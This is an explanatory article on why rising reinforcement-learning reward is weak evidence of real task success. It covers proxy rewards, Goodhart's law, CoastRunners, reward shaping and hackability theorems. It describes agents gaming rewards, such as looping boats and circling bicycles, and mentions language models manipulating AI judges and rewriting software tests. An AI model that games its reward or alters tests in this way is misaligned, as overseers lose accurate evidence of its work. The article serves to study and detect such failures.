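# Why a higher reward is weak evidence that an AI system is doing its task

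## Reward, return and what a rising score can show

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a program gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games such as Go, and shape the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. During training, they usually watch a graph of the score and tend to read a rising line as progress on the intended task, but how well it shows that progress depends on what the score measures.

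### Policy, trajectory, reward and return

OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers from the company that makes ChatGPT, sets out the standard vocabulary. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: situations, actions and outcomes in order. The reward is the number that the system receives for a step or, in the case of a language model, often for a finished answer. The return, written G, is the total over one attempt:

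G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Some versions of the return discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting favours rewards that come soon, and it keeps the sum finite when an attempt has no fixed end.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot sorts parcels and earns one point whenever a sensor above the correct bin detects a parcel dropping in. Over four steps it earns 1, 0, 1 and 1, so its undiscounted return is 3. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.54.

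Any single return depends partly on luck, because parcels arrive in a different order each time and the policy may choose at random among actions. The goal of training is therefore to maximize the expected return, J, which is the average of G over all the attempts the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. If three attempts bring returns of 3, 5 and 4, the natural estimate of J is 4. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the search for the policy with the highest J as an instance of maximum expected utility, the principle of choosing the option whose outcomes have the highest average value on a given scale.

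*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats return as a way of expressing preferences. Of two trajectories, the one with the higher return ranks above the other, and expected return ranks policies the same way. But the ranking comes from the reward function, the formula or program that assigns the points, and a warehouse manager who watched the same two attempts might rank them the other way round.

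### Proxy reward and true reward

The points from the bin sensor are a proxy reward, meaning the reward that a program computes and training optimises. But the manager wants parcels in the right bins at the end of the shift, and a measure of that would be the true reward. Experimenters who build a small artificial world can write down a true reward and keep it out of training to compare with the proxy. Outside such experiments, people usually don't have one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for complex tasks it is often better to treat any reward function as a proxy for the objective than as its definition.

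Designers often move the proxy further from the goal for practical reasons. A robot that earns points only for finished work may take a very long time to learn anything, so designers add points for steps they think lead towards the goal, such as gripping a parcel. This is called reward shaping. The extra points speed up learning, but they also let the robot earn reward without sorting parcels.

Language models are also trained on proxies, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the main kinds. A reward model is a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and it reduces many considerations to one number. An AI judge has the blind spots of the model that does the judging. Developers of mathematical and coding systems often use a verifier, an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, that accepts or rejects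 an answer. Its verdict can look objective even though it typically examines only the final answer and not how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues stress that each of these evaluators gives the same score to different behaviours. A flawed evaluator may, for example, score a fabricated argument as highly as a valid proof.

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the intended task. The parcel robot could repeatedly lift a parcel out of the bin and drop it back under the sensor. Similarly, a boat in a racing game can outscore its rivals by circling to hit bonus targets without finishing the race. Researchers call a proxy reward and a true reward a hackable pair if a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

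Training is designed to raise the proxy. The algorithm makes actions more likely according to the points they earn, whether or not they accomplish the task. If honest sorting and the dropping trick earn the same number of points, it reinforces them equally, and if the trick earns more points per minute, training favours the trick. A rising score is therefore good evidence that the optimisation works, but it doesn't show whether the system is sorting properly, which is what the manager wants to know.

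### How much a rising return should change a belief

Suppose the manager is weighing two hypotheses: the robot does the task, or it has found a loophole. A rising return fits the hope that it does the task very well, and that is why the graph is persuasive. It may fit the loophole almost as well. The likelihood ratio captures the comparison:

likelihood ratio = P(rising return if the system does the task) ÷ P(rising return if it has found a loophole)

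Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. From experience with similar robots, the manager starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the robot does the task, which is a probability of 80%. A robot that does the task would show a rising return with probability 0.95, and a robot with a loophole would show one with probability 0.90. Seeing the return rise therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The odds move from 4 to 1 to about 4.22 to 1, and the probability rises from 80% to about 81%.

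The manager now counts the parcels in the bins after a sample of attempts. This is an audit, which checks selected trajectories or answers against the intended task by a means independent of the reward. A robot that is doing the task passes with probability 0.90, since the count can be wrong and the robot sometimes performs poorly. A robot with a loophole passes with probability 0.05. A pass is therefore 18 times as likely if the robot is doing the task, which raises the odds that it is from 4 to 1 to 72 to 1, and the probability from 80% to about 98.6%. The table adds the disappointing results, each again starting from 80%.

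| Observation | Probability if it does the task | Probability if it has a loophole | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return rises | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 81% |
| Return does not rise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Direct check passed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Direct check failed | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 30% |

In this example, the manager learns more from a flat graph than from a rising one, because both kinds of robot usually produce a rise. Repeated rises do not help much either. Even if each one were independent evidence, the manager would need 54 of them to match one passed check. They are not independent, because the same sensor awards the points each time and a trick that worked in one attempt will work in the next.

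The 0.90 describes only robots that have already found a loophole, and their return should rise almost by definition. The rarity of loopholes should be accounted for in the starting odds rather than by lowering the 0.90.

Knowing how many points a loophole can earn can legitimately lower that figure. If engineers know that the dropping trick can never earn more than 50 points an hour, a return of 80 an hour is strong evidence against that trick. But if only 200 parcels arrived during a shift and the robot scored 900, the score is good evidence of a loophole. So the size of a return can be more informative than whether it rose or fell, provided somebody knows what honest work and cheating would each earn.

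The parcel count is a simple form of behavioural evidence, which is what people learn by looking at what a system did, apart from the reward it received. Such evidence can also be poor. If the count relied on the same faulty sensor, its ratio would be close to 1 for the same reason as the return's.

### Severe tests

A second argument for the same verdict comes from the philosophy of statistics. Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. A rising return and a passed parcel count both agree with the claim that the robot sorts parcels. If that claim were false, the return would have detected this with a probability of only 0.10, and the count with a probability of 0.95.

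Mayo regards severity as a rival to the likelihood ratio, and two of the objections to the ratio matter here. One is that it compares only two hypotheses and may leave out others. Mayo discusses a single white swan, which refutes the claim that all swans are black. The ratio therefore gives unlimited support over that claim to the claim that 90% of swans are white, although one bird hardly tests the 90% figure. The parcel example has a similar weakness if "loophole" means only the dropping trick. A robot that sorts small parcels and leaves large ones on the floor has no loophole in that sense, but it might well pass a careless count. The 98.6% figure holds only if the 0.05 covers every way of failing the task, each weighted by how plausible it is.

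Mayo's other objection concerns selection. Suppose an engineer audits ten robots, all of which have found loopholes, and reports only one that passed. Each had a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. A ratio of 18 computed from the reported robot alone would be badly misleading. A Bayesian can correct the calculation by treating the selection as part of the data, but only if the engineer discloses it. Reinforcement learning involves selection on a much larger scale, because the algorithm searches a vast range of possible policies for those with high returns. The finished policy was almost certain to have a high return before anyone looked, so Mayo's second condition fails. Both accounts agree that in practice the parcel count deserves far more weight than the graph.

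### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed the problem earlier. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern helped spread in 1997.

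Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Some of the illustrations below come from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper about agents that are part of the world they act on.

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, as a coach does who picks basketball players by height alone.
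- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal, such as carrying an umbrella in order to make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

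These mechanisms weaken a score as evidence to different degrees. In the simplest regressional case, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, a higher score still predicts a better result, but the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. If goal and noise vary equally around zero, a score of 4 predicts a true value of about 2. Under the other mechanisms, a higher score can be unrelated to the result or even predict a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between measure and goal, known as the tail of the gap. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the gap has a long tail.

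According to *Embedded Agency*, as optimisation becomes more powerful, the effects tend to appear in a rough order, with regressional ones first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. An audit of a lightly trained system may therefore find nothing wrong, and the same system may fail after more training on the same reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal effect in language models. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper's models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and it warned that its results might not carry over to stronger models. By 2026, Wang and colleagues' catalogue of reward hacking included manipulating AI judges and rewriting software tests.

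### When the reward deserves trust

Weak evidence still moves the estimate in the right direction, here from 80% to 81%, and in many settings the ratio is higher than 1.06. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the proxy and the true reward diverged. They built small artificial worlds, including grids, branching trees and worlds with random rules. In each, they drew a true reward at random and made a series of proxies by blending it with a second random reward. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength and tracked the true reward, which the optimisation never used. In 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose at first and later fell, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)".

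That percentage is not an estimate for commercial systems, because their designers do not choose rewards at random and their policies can exploit a reward in far more ways. The geometry behind the result applies more generally. Karwowski and colleagues treat a reward function as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every combination of situation and action. After removing differences that cannot affect how policies compare, they use the angle between two arrows to measure how much the rewards disagree. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank every policy identically. At any angle below 90 degrees, the two returns almost always rise together at the start of optimisation. Early gains in the proxy are therefore better evidence of real improvement than late ones, but the graph does not show where the early part ends.

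At an angle of zero, where the reward is the task itself, a high return is strong evidence. Go comes close to this. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, got its score from the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives that score as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, so a program cannot get +1 without winning. If a program that cannot play well had only a 1% chance of a high score against strong opponents (another invented figure), and a good one had a 95% chance, the ratio would be 95. Starting odds of 4 to 1 would become 380 to 1, a probability of 99.7%.

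Average return depends on the opponent. When a program plays against itself, every win for one side is a loss for the other, so the average return over both sides stays at zero however strong the program becomes. Evidence of strength has to come from games against a different opponent. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report such a match for a closely related DeepMind program. After three days of learning from self-play, it won by 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

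## The boat race: a higher score without finishing

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe what happened when the company trained a reinforcement learning agent with those points as its reward.

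The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It never finished the course, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The game was part of an internal benchmark that OpenAI used to measure how well learning systems perform at racing games. The company had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it used the score both as the reward in training and as the measure of racing ability afterwards. A score 20% above the human average would have looked like better-than-human racing to someone who read only the benchmark results.

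According to OpenAI, circling earned more points than a player can get by completing the course normally. A score above the maximum for normal play is good evidence of a loophole, like the 900 points from 200 parcels in the warehouse. But someone would have had to work out that maximum first. Beating the human average isn't enough to show a loophole, because an excellent racer could do that too.

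### A payment that repeats

The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, so a reward it can collect repeatedly may add up to more than any single reward. Finishing the race also ends the attempt, after which the agent can't collect more.

In an example with invented numbers, a clean run of the course takes 100 seconds, earns 4,000 points and ends the attempt, while each circuit of the lagoon takes 15 seconds and earns 300 points. The racing boat earns 40 points a second and the circling boat only 20, but the racing boat stops earning when it finishes. The circling boat matches its 4,000 points after 200 seconds and has 6,000 after five minutes.

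With a time limit of three minutes, circling would earn only 3,600 points, and racing would earn more under the same reward. An engineer who trains the agent on short attempts might therefore see it race properly and discover the circling only after raising the limit.

The discount factor can similarly change which behavior scores higher. Suppose there is no time limit and the racer's points arrive evenly over the 100 seconds. If γ is 0.99 per second, the race is worth about 2,500 discounted points and endless circling is worth about 1,800. Raising γ to 0.999 makes circling worth more, at about 19,800 points compared with about 3,800 for the race.

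Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the boat race into a small test on a board of squares. They paired the visible reward with a hidden score that serves as the true reward. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which reuses the board, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile for eight steps also earns 4 points.

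Completing the lap and stepping on and off a tile earn the same visible reward, so that reward is no evidence of which one an agent is doing. The hidden score adds a point for each clockwise move and subtracts one for each move the other way, which gives 8 for the lap and 0 for stepping on and off. Agents trained on the visible reward alone learn to step on and off by themselves.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

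The fault appeared before CoastRunners, and it can occur even when the original reward is sound. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a shaping reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away.

The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". If the shaping reward were one point for every metre gained towards a distant goal, a circle with a radius of 30 metres would earn about 60 points on the half that approaches the goal. The other half would take the bicycle 60 metres back without losing points, so it could earn the same points again on the next lap.

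An obvious fix is to subtract one point for every metre moved away from the goal. Riding in a full circle then earns no net points, while riding to the goal still earns the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. A step from situation s to situation s′ then earns the extra reward

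F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the return. The theorem states that the best policies with this extra reward are exactly the best policies without it, whatever potentials the designer chooses. A poor choice may slow learning down, but it cannot make riding in circles the best policy if it was not the best already.

The proof for a closed loop is short. Let γ = 1, and let the bicycle ride from A to B to C and back to A. Its shaping rewards are

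[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the loop earns nothing extra. The same cancellation works along any path of T steps, with discounting included:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here F₀ is the shaping reward for the first step, s₀ is the starting situation and s_T is the last one. If the designer sets the potential of the last situation to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change that number, because s₀ is set before it acts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

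When γ is below 1, a single loop can leave a small remainder, but later payments offset it and the total is still −Φ(s₀).

Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example. A bicycle moves along a short track where each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction makes a forward step worth 2 points and leaves a backward step at −1. The bicycle can therefore keep gaining points by going forward and back, 1 point each time. Klassen then replaces the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track. A forward step is still worth 2 points, but a backward step now loses 4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

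### Limits of the guarantee

The cancellation requires both the matching discount factor and a final potential of zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also states these conditions for attempts of fixed length. If an attempt can stop anywhere and the last potential stays in the sum, the agent earns extra reward for being in a high-potential place when time runs out.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy come out best in some task, unless it only rescales the whole reward or the designer knows more about how the task works. One published method let the potentials change during learning so that people could give any advice they liked, and its inventors claimed that the best policy would stay the same. In *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) showed, by proof and by experiment, that bad advice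 could change it. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning.

In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) apply the theorem to software that decides when a language model should look something up, check its work or submit an answer. They prove that a bonus for a particular action can change which policy is best. For example, a system that earns points for checking may check unnecessarily. They therefore reward only the quality of the finished task. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) report that unsafe shaping is also common in published rewards for self-driving cars.

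Potential-based shaping would not have fixed CoastRunners, because it is guaranteed to preserve the base reward's ranking of policies, even when that ranking is wrong. The targets were the game's own score, and there was no underlying reward for finishing, although *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In the invented example, a five-minute attempt earns 6,000 points for circling and 4,000 for racing. Potential-based shaping would add the same amount to both, so circling would still lead by 2,000.

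Fixing this requires changing the base reward. If each target gave points only once, the boat could earn only 300 points in the lagoon, and it would easily score more by racing. A large prize for finishing would also work if it exceeded anything the boat could earn by circling until the time limit. OpenAI instead suggested having the agent imitate human players, most of whom try to finish, or having people rate its attempts. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough.

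### Catching the loop

The easiest audit is to count how often the boat finishes. Suppose a boat that races properly finishes 90% of its attempts and one that circles finishes 1%. One unfinished attempt is then about as strong evidence against proper racing as a failed parcel count was against proper sorting. Two independent unfinished attempts lower an 80% belief that the boat is racing properly to about 4%. These numbers are also invented, but the real agent's finish rate would have been equally clear evidence.

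Lap times would show when a boat reaches the finish line only after ten minutes of collecting targets, which the finish rate misses. Watching a single attempt from start to end would have been even more informative, because an observer would have seen the boat circling in a lagoon while on fire without having to anticipate it.

Wang, Tang and colleagues automated a version of the finish-rate check in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). They had a language model write shaping rewards for small puzzles, such as finding a key and opening a door. Their program raises a warning if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent solves the puzzle in fewer than 20% of its attempts. They call this rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking. It also needs a clear definition of success. Checks of this kind raised false alarms on simulated running tasks, which have no finish.

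A record of positions can also expose a loop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the boat-race board to several language models without telling them the goal. In one attempt, the list of visited squares showed GPT-5-mini moving back and forth between two squares from step 36 onwards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had the higher average reward, about 24 against GPT-5-mini's 9, so here the visible score ranked the better racer higher.

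An agent may loop because the reward encourages it or because the agent has learned badly. To find out which, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the bad attempt just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the two returns. For CoastRunners, the changed version would have the boat leave the lagoon and finish the course. If that version earns less, the reward probably contains a loophole, and more training with it is unlikely to help.

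### Who is at fault

One objection to calling this behaviour "hacking" is that the agent did nothing wrong. It maximised the reward it received, and people designed that reward. Knox and colleagues say that the usual terms unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed measure. Krakovna and colleagues trace such cases to a badly specified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that finding an unexpected loophole is a good sign for researchers who only want to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given objective.

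Leike and colleagues accept that it can seem unfair to judge an agent by a hidden score. They defend the practice because they expect the same situation in real, safety-critical uses, where the reward never fully specifies what the designer wants.

The objection is right about blame, but it doesn't make the score better evidence of racing ability. The CoastRunners score was good evidence that the algorithm could find ways to earn points, but OpenAI had included the game to measure racing, and for that purpose the score was misleading. Better algorithms can make the error worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended behaviour. A benchmark that ranks algorithms by points would then put an algorithm that finishes the race below one that stays in the lagoon collecting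 points.

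## The cleaning robot: when more reward must mean better work

The lagoon in CoastRunners was a flaw in one game's scoring. A more careful designer might hope to write a proxy reward that no policy can exploit, so that proxy return never rises while true return falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when such a proxy exists, starting with the example of a household robot and three rooms.

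### Three rooms

The robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward function lists a value for each room, in that order, and the return is the total value of the rooms the robot cleans. Suppose the owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the designer leaves out the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0].

This proxy is safe. The robot can raise its proxy return only by cleaning more of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true return. It might stop cleaning the kitchen to do so, but that would subtract only 1, so the true return rises or stays the same.

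If the designer leaves out the bedroom as well, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0] and the guarantee fails. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers its true return from 2 to 1.

Rounding can cause the same problem. Suppose the true values are [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy counts rooms, [1, 1, 1]. Any two rooms are worth more than any one room, and all three are worth more than any two, so the proxy is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together. The proxy gives 1 point for the better plan and 2 for the worse one.

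Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb: omissions are harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any one thing kept in. The rule works when the rooms are equally valuable, but it can fail when they aren't. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values [1, 1.5, 0.6] and proxy values [1, 1.5, 0]. The omitted kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms. Yet a robot that switches from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning only the bedroom raises its proxy return from 1 to 1.5 and lowers its true return from 1.6 to 1.5. The omitted value has to be compared with the smallest nonzero difference in proxy return between two plans, which here is only 0.5.

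Even when a proxy is safe, a higher return on it can be weak evidence of progress. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the bedroom can raise its proxy return from 1 to 2 without making the house any cleaner.

### Hackable pairs

The formal definition covers any two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. They are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

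J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. One return may still stay the same while the other changes. It doesn't matter which reward is the proxy, because if switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other, switching back does the opposite.

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. Or one may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, so it can never rise while the other falls. Skalse and colleagues found that whether any other unhackable pairs exist depends on which policies the robot can use.

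The three-room robot had eight plans, since it either cleaned each room or did not. The proxy [1, 1, 0] was safe for those fixed plans, but it is hackable once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. Its expected return is 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. Switching to always cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return to 1 and lowers the true return to 1.

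### Visit counts and the theorem

The general proof relies on visit counts. A policy's visit count for a situation s and an action a is the expected number of times it takes that action in that situation, with later occasions discounted:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t)

For example, if a robot is certain to clean the attic at step 0 and again at step 2, and γ is 0.9, its visit count for cleaning the attic is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. If each cleaning earns 2 points, this contributes 3.62 to the return. Adding up the contributions of all situations and actions gives the whole expected return:

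J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

This formula is linear in the visit counts because it multiplies each count by a fixed reward and adds the results. If one policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two others, then for any reward function, its expected return is halfway between theirs.

Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not generally average their visit counts. Skalse and colleagues describe a hallway where an agent can go left or right. If the agent tosses a coin once at the start and keeps going in that direction, its visit counts are halfway between those of "always left" and "always right". If it tosses a new coin at every step, it wanders back and forth and generally has different counts.

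Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because return is linear in those counts, the points with equal return under any non-trivial reward form a flat sheet, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. For two such rewards, two sheets pass through each policy. If the sheets have different tilts, they cross, and between them is a wedge where one return is higher than at that policy and the other is lower. If the policy is surrounded by other policies, so that a small step in any possible direction leads to another one, some of them lie in the wedge, and any one of those makes the pair of rewards hackable.

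The two rewards in an unhackable pair must therefore share the same sheet, with higher returns on the same side of it. By linearity, this agreement extends from the small neighbourhood to all other policies, so the two rewards are equivalent.

The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, contains such neighbourhoods because small changes to the probabilities give new policies. Over that set, a pair of rewards is therefore unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. If the angle between two rewards, as Karwowski and colleagues measure it, is above zero, there is a wedge of policy changes that raise one reward and lower the other.

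The problem remains even if we ignore bad policies. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for the set of policies whose return falls within a fixed margin of the best, however small that margin is. The result also holds for the set of policies that nearly always take one action in each situation but sometimes explore.

### A limited choice of policies

The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight plans, because the points have gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function on such a set, there is another non-trivial reward function that is not equivalent to the first and is unhackable with respect to it. Their proof gradually turns a reward function into its opposite. Two policies' returns must become equal before their ranking can reverse, so stopping at the first such tie gives a reward function that ties some policies the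 original ranked differently but reverses no rankings. In the three-room house, lowering the kitchen's value from 1 leads to a tie at 0, where cleaning the kitchen doesn't change the reward. Below 0, the robot would earn more by leaving the kitchen dirty.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so if the first reward ranks one policy above the other, a second non-trivial reward either ranks them the same way or reverses them. The paper also shows that a correct reward is not enough when the robot trains in an inaccurate simulator, because two policies may rank in the opposite order in the real world. For large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable, and restricting training to a finite set does not generally remove the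 risk.

### Whether training meets the bad pair

The definition of hackability depends only on whether a bad pair of policies exists, not on how likely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. In principle, some policy might neglect the dishes and solve climate change, with a low proxy return and an enormous true return. That policy could make the reward hackable, but training on dishes is very unlikely to find it.

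The paper describes simple policies with a high true return and a low proxy return as more worrying, because training may find them early and people may come to trust the proxy before the true return falls.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses or weight each reversal by how likely it is to occur. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues as less strict. That definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward.

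The theorem therefore does not establish how likely a loophole is, but it does mean that the warehouse manager cannot rule one out just because the reward looks sensible. For systems that optimise a reward, Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. They would use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, and have people validate the policy before using it.

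### Whether one number can express the task

So far the owner's wishes have been written as a list of numbers, but it is not obvious that every task can be written that way. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a related argument, that the various abilities of intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

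Their best argument is that a single number can express many kinds of goal. It can combine several objectives with different weights, balance the present against the future, and reflect a preference for or against risk. A system that could maximise any such number would not need a new method for each kind of goal. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton stressed that the claim is about the problem and not the solution. Reward specifies what the agent should achieve, and the agent may still need a model of the world to achieve it.

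In one sense, the reward hypothesis is easy to satisfy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a single fixed policy, a designer can give +1 for every action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every situation.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that intelligent agents usually have several conflicting objectives and that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. For example, one cleaning plan might score 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, a second 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4 (invented numbers). If the two weights add up to 1, the weighted sum for one of the first two plans is always at least 5, while the compromise gets 4, so no choice of weights selects the compromise, even if the owner likes it best.

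They propose keeping a separate reward for each objective, so that the agent can adapt quickly when the owner's priorities change. An agent that has seen only the total can't tell how much each objective contributed. They also argue that generality is a reason to use separate rewards rather than a single one, because a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore handles single rewards too, but not the other way round.

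A defender of single rewards can answer that the reward need not be a weighted sum. If each plan's reward is the lower of its two scores, the three plans get 0, 0 and 4, and the compromise ranks first. However, this reward cannot be split into fixed amounts for separate actions, because the value of another minute of quiet depends on how clean the house will be by the end of the day. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of the history a reward may depend on.

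### Two tools and two rooms

A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the situation, the action and perhaps the next situation), not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

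The paper's smallest interesting example has two situations and two possible actions, and the acceptable policies use each action once. Suppose a robot cleans the hall and then the study, and must mop one and vacuum the other. Let m₁ and v₁ be the points for mopping and vacuuming the hall, and m₂ and v₂ the points for mopping and vacuuming the study.

| Hall | Study | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
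| Mop | Vacuum | Yes | m₁ + v₂ |
| Vacuum | Mop | Yes | v₁ + m₂ |
| Mop | Mop | No | m₁ + m₂ |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | No | v₁ + v₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable plans add up to m₁ + v₁ + m₂ + v₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans earned more than both unacceptable plans, the acceptable plans' total would be larger. So no choice of points can express the task. Discounting does not help, since it only multiplies m₂ and v₂ by the same factor.

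A simple remedy is to include the tool the robot used in the hall in the description of its situation when it is in the study. The designer can then give a point for switching tools. Abel and colleagues showed in later work that a similar extension of the situation resolves their example. The critics are right about the original description of the task, but a single number can work with a richer description, as the defenders argue.

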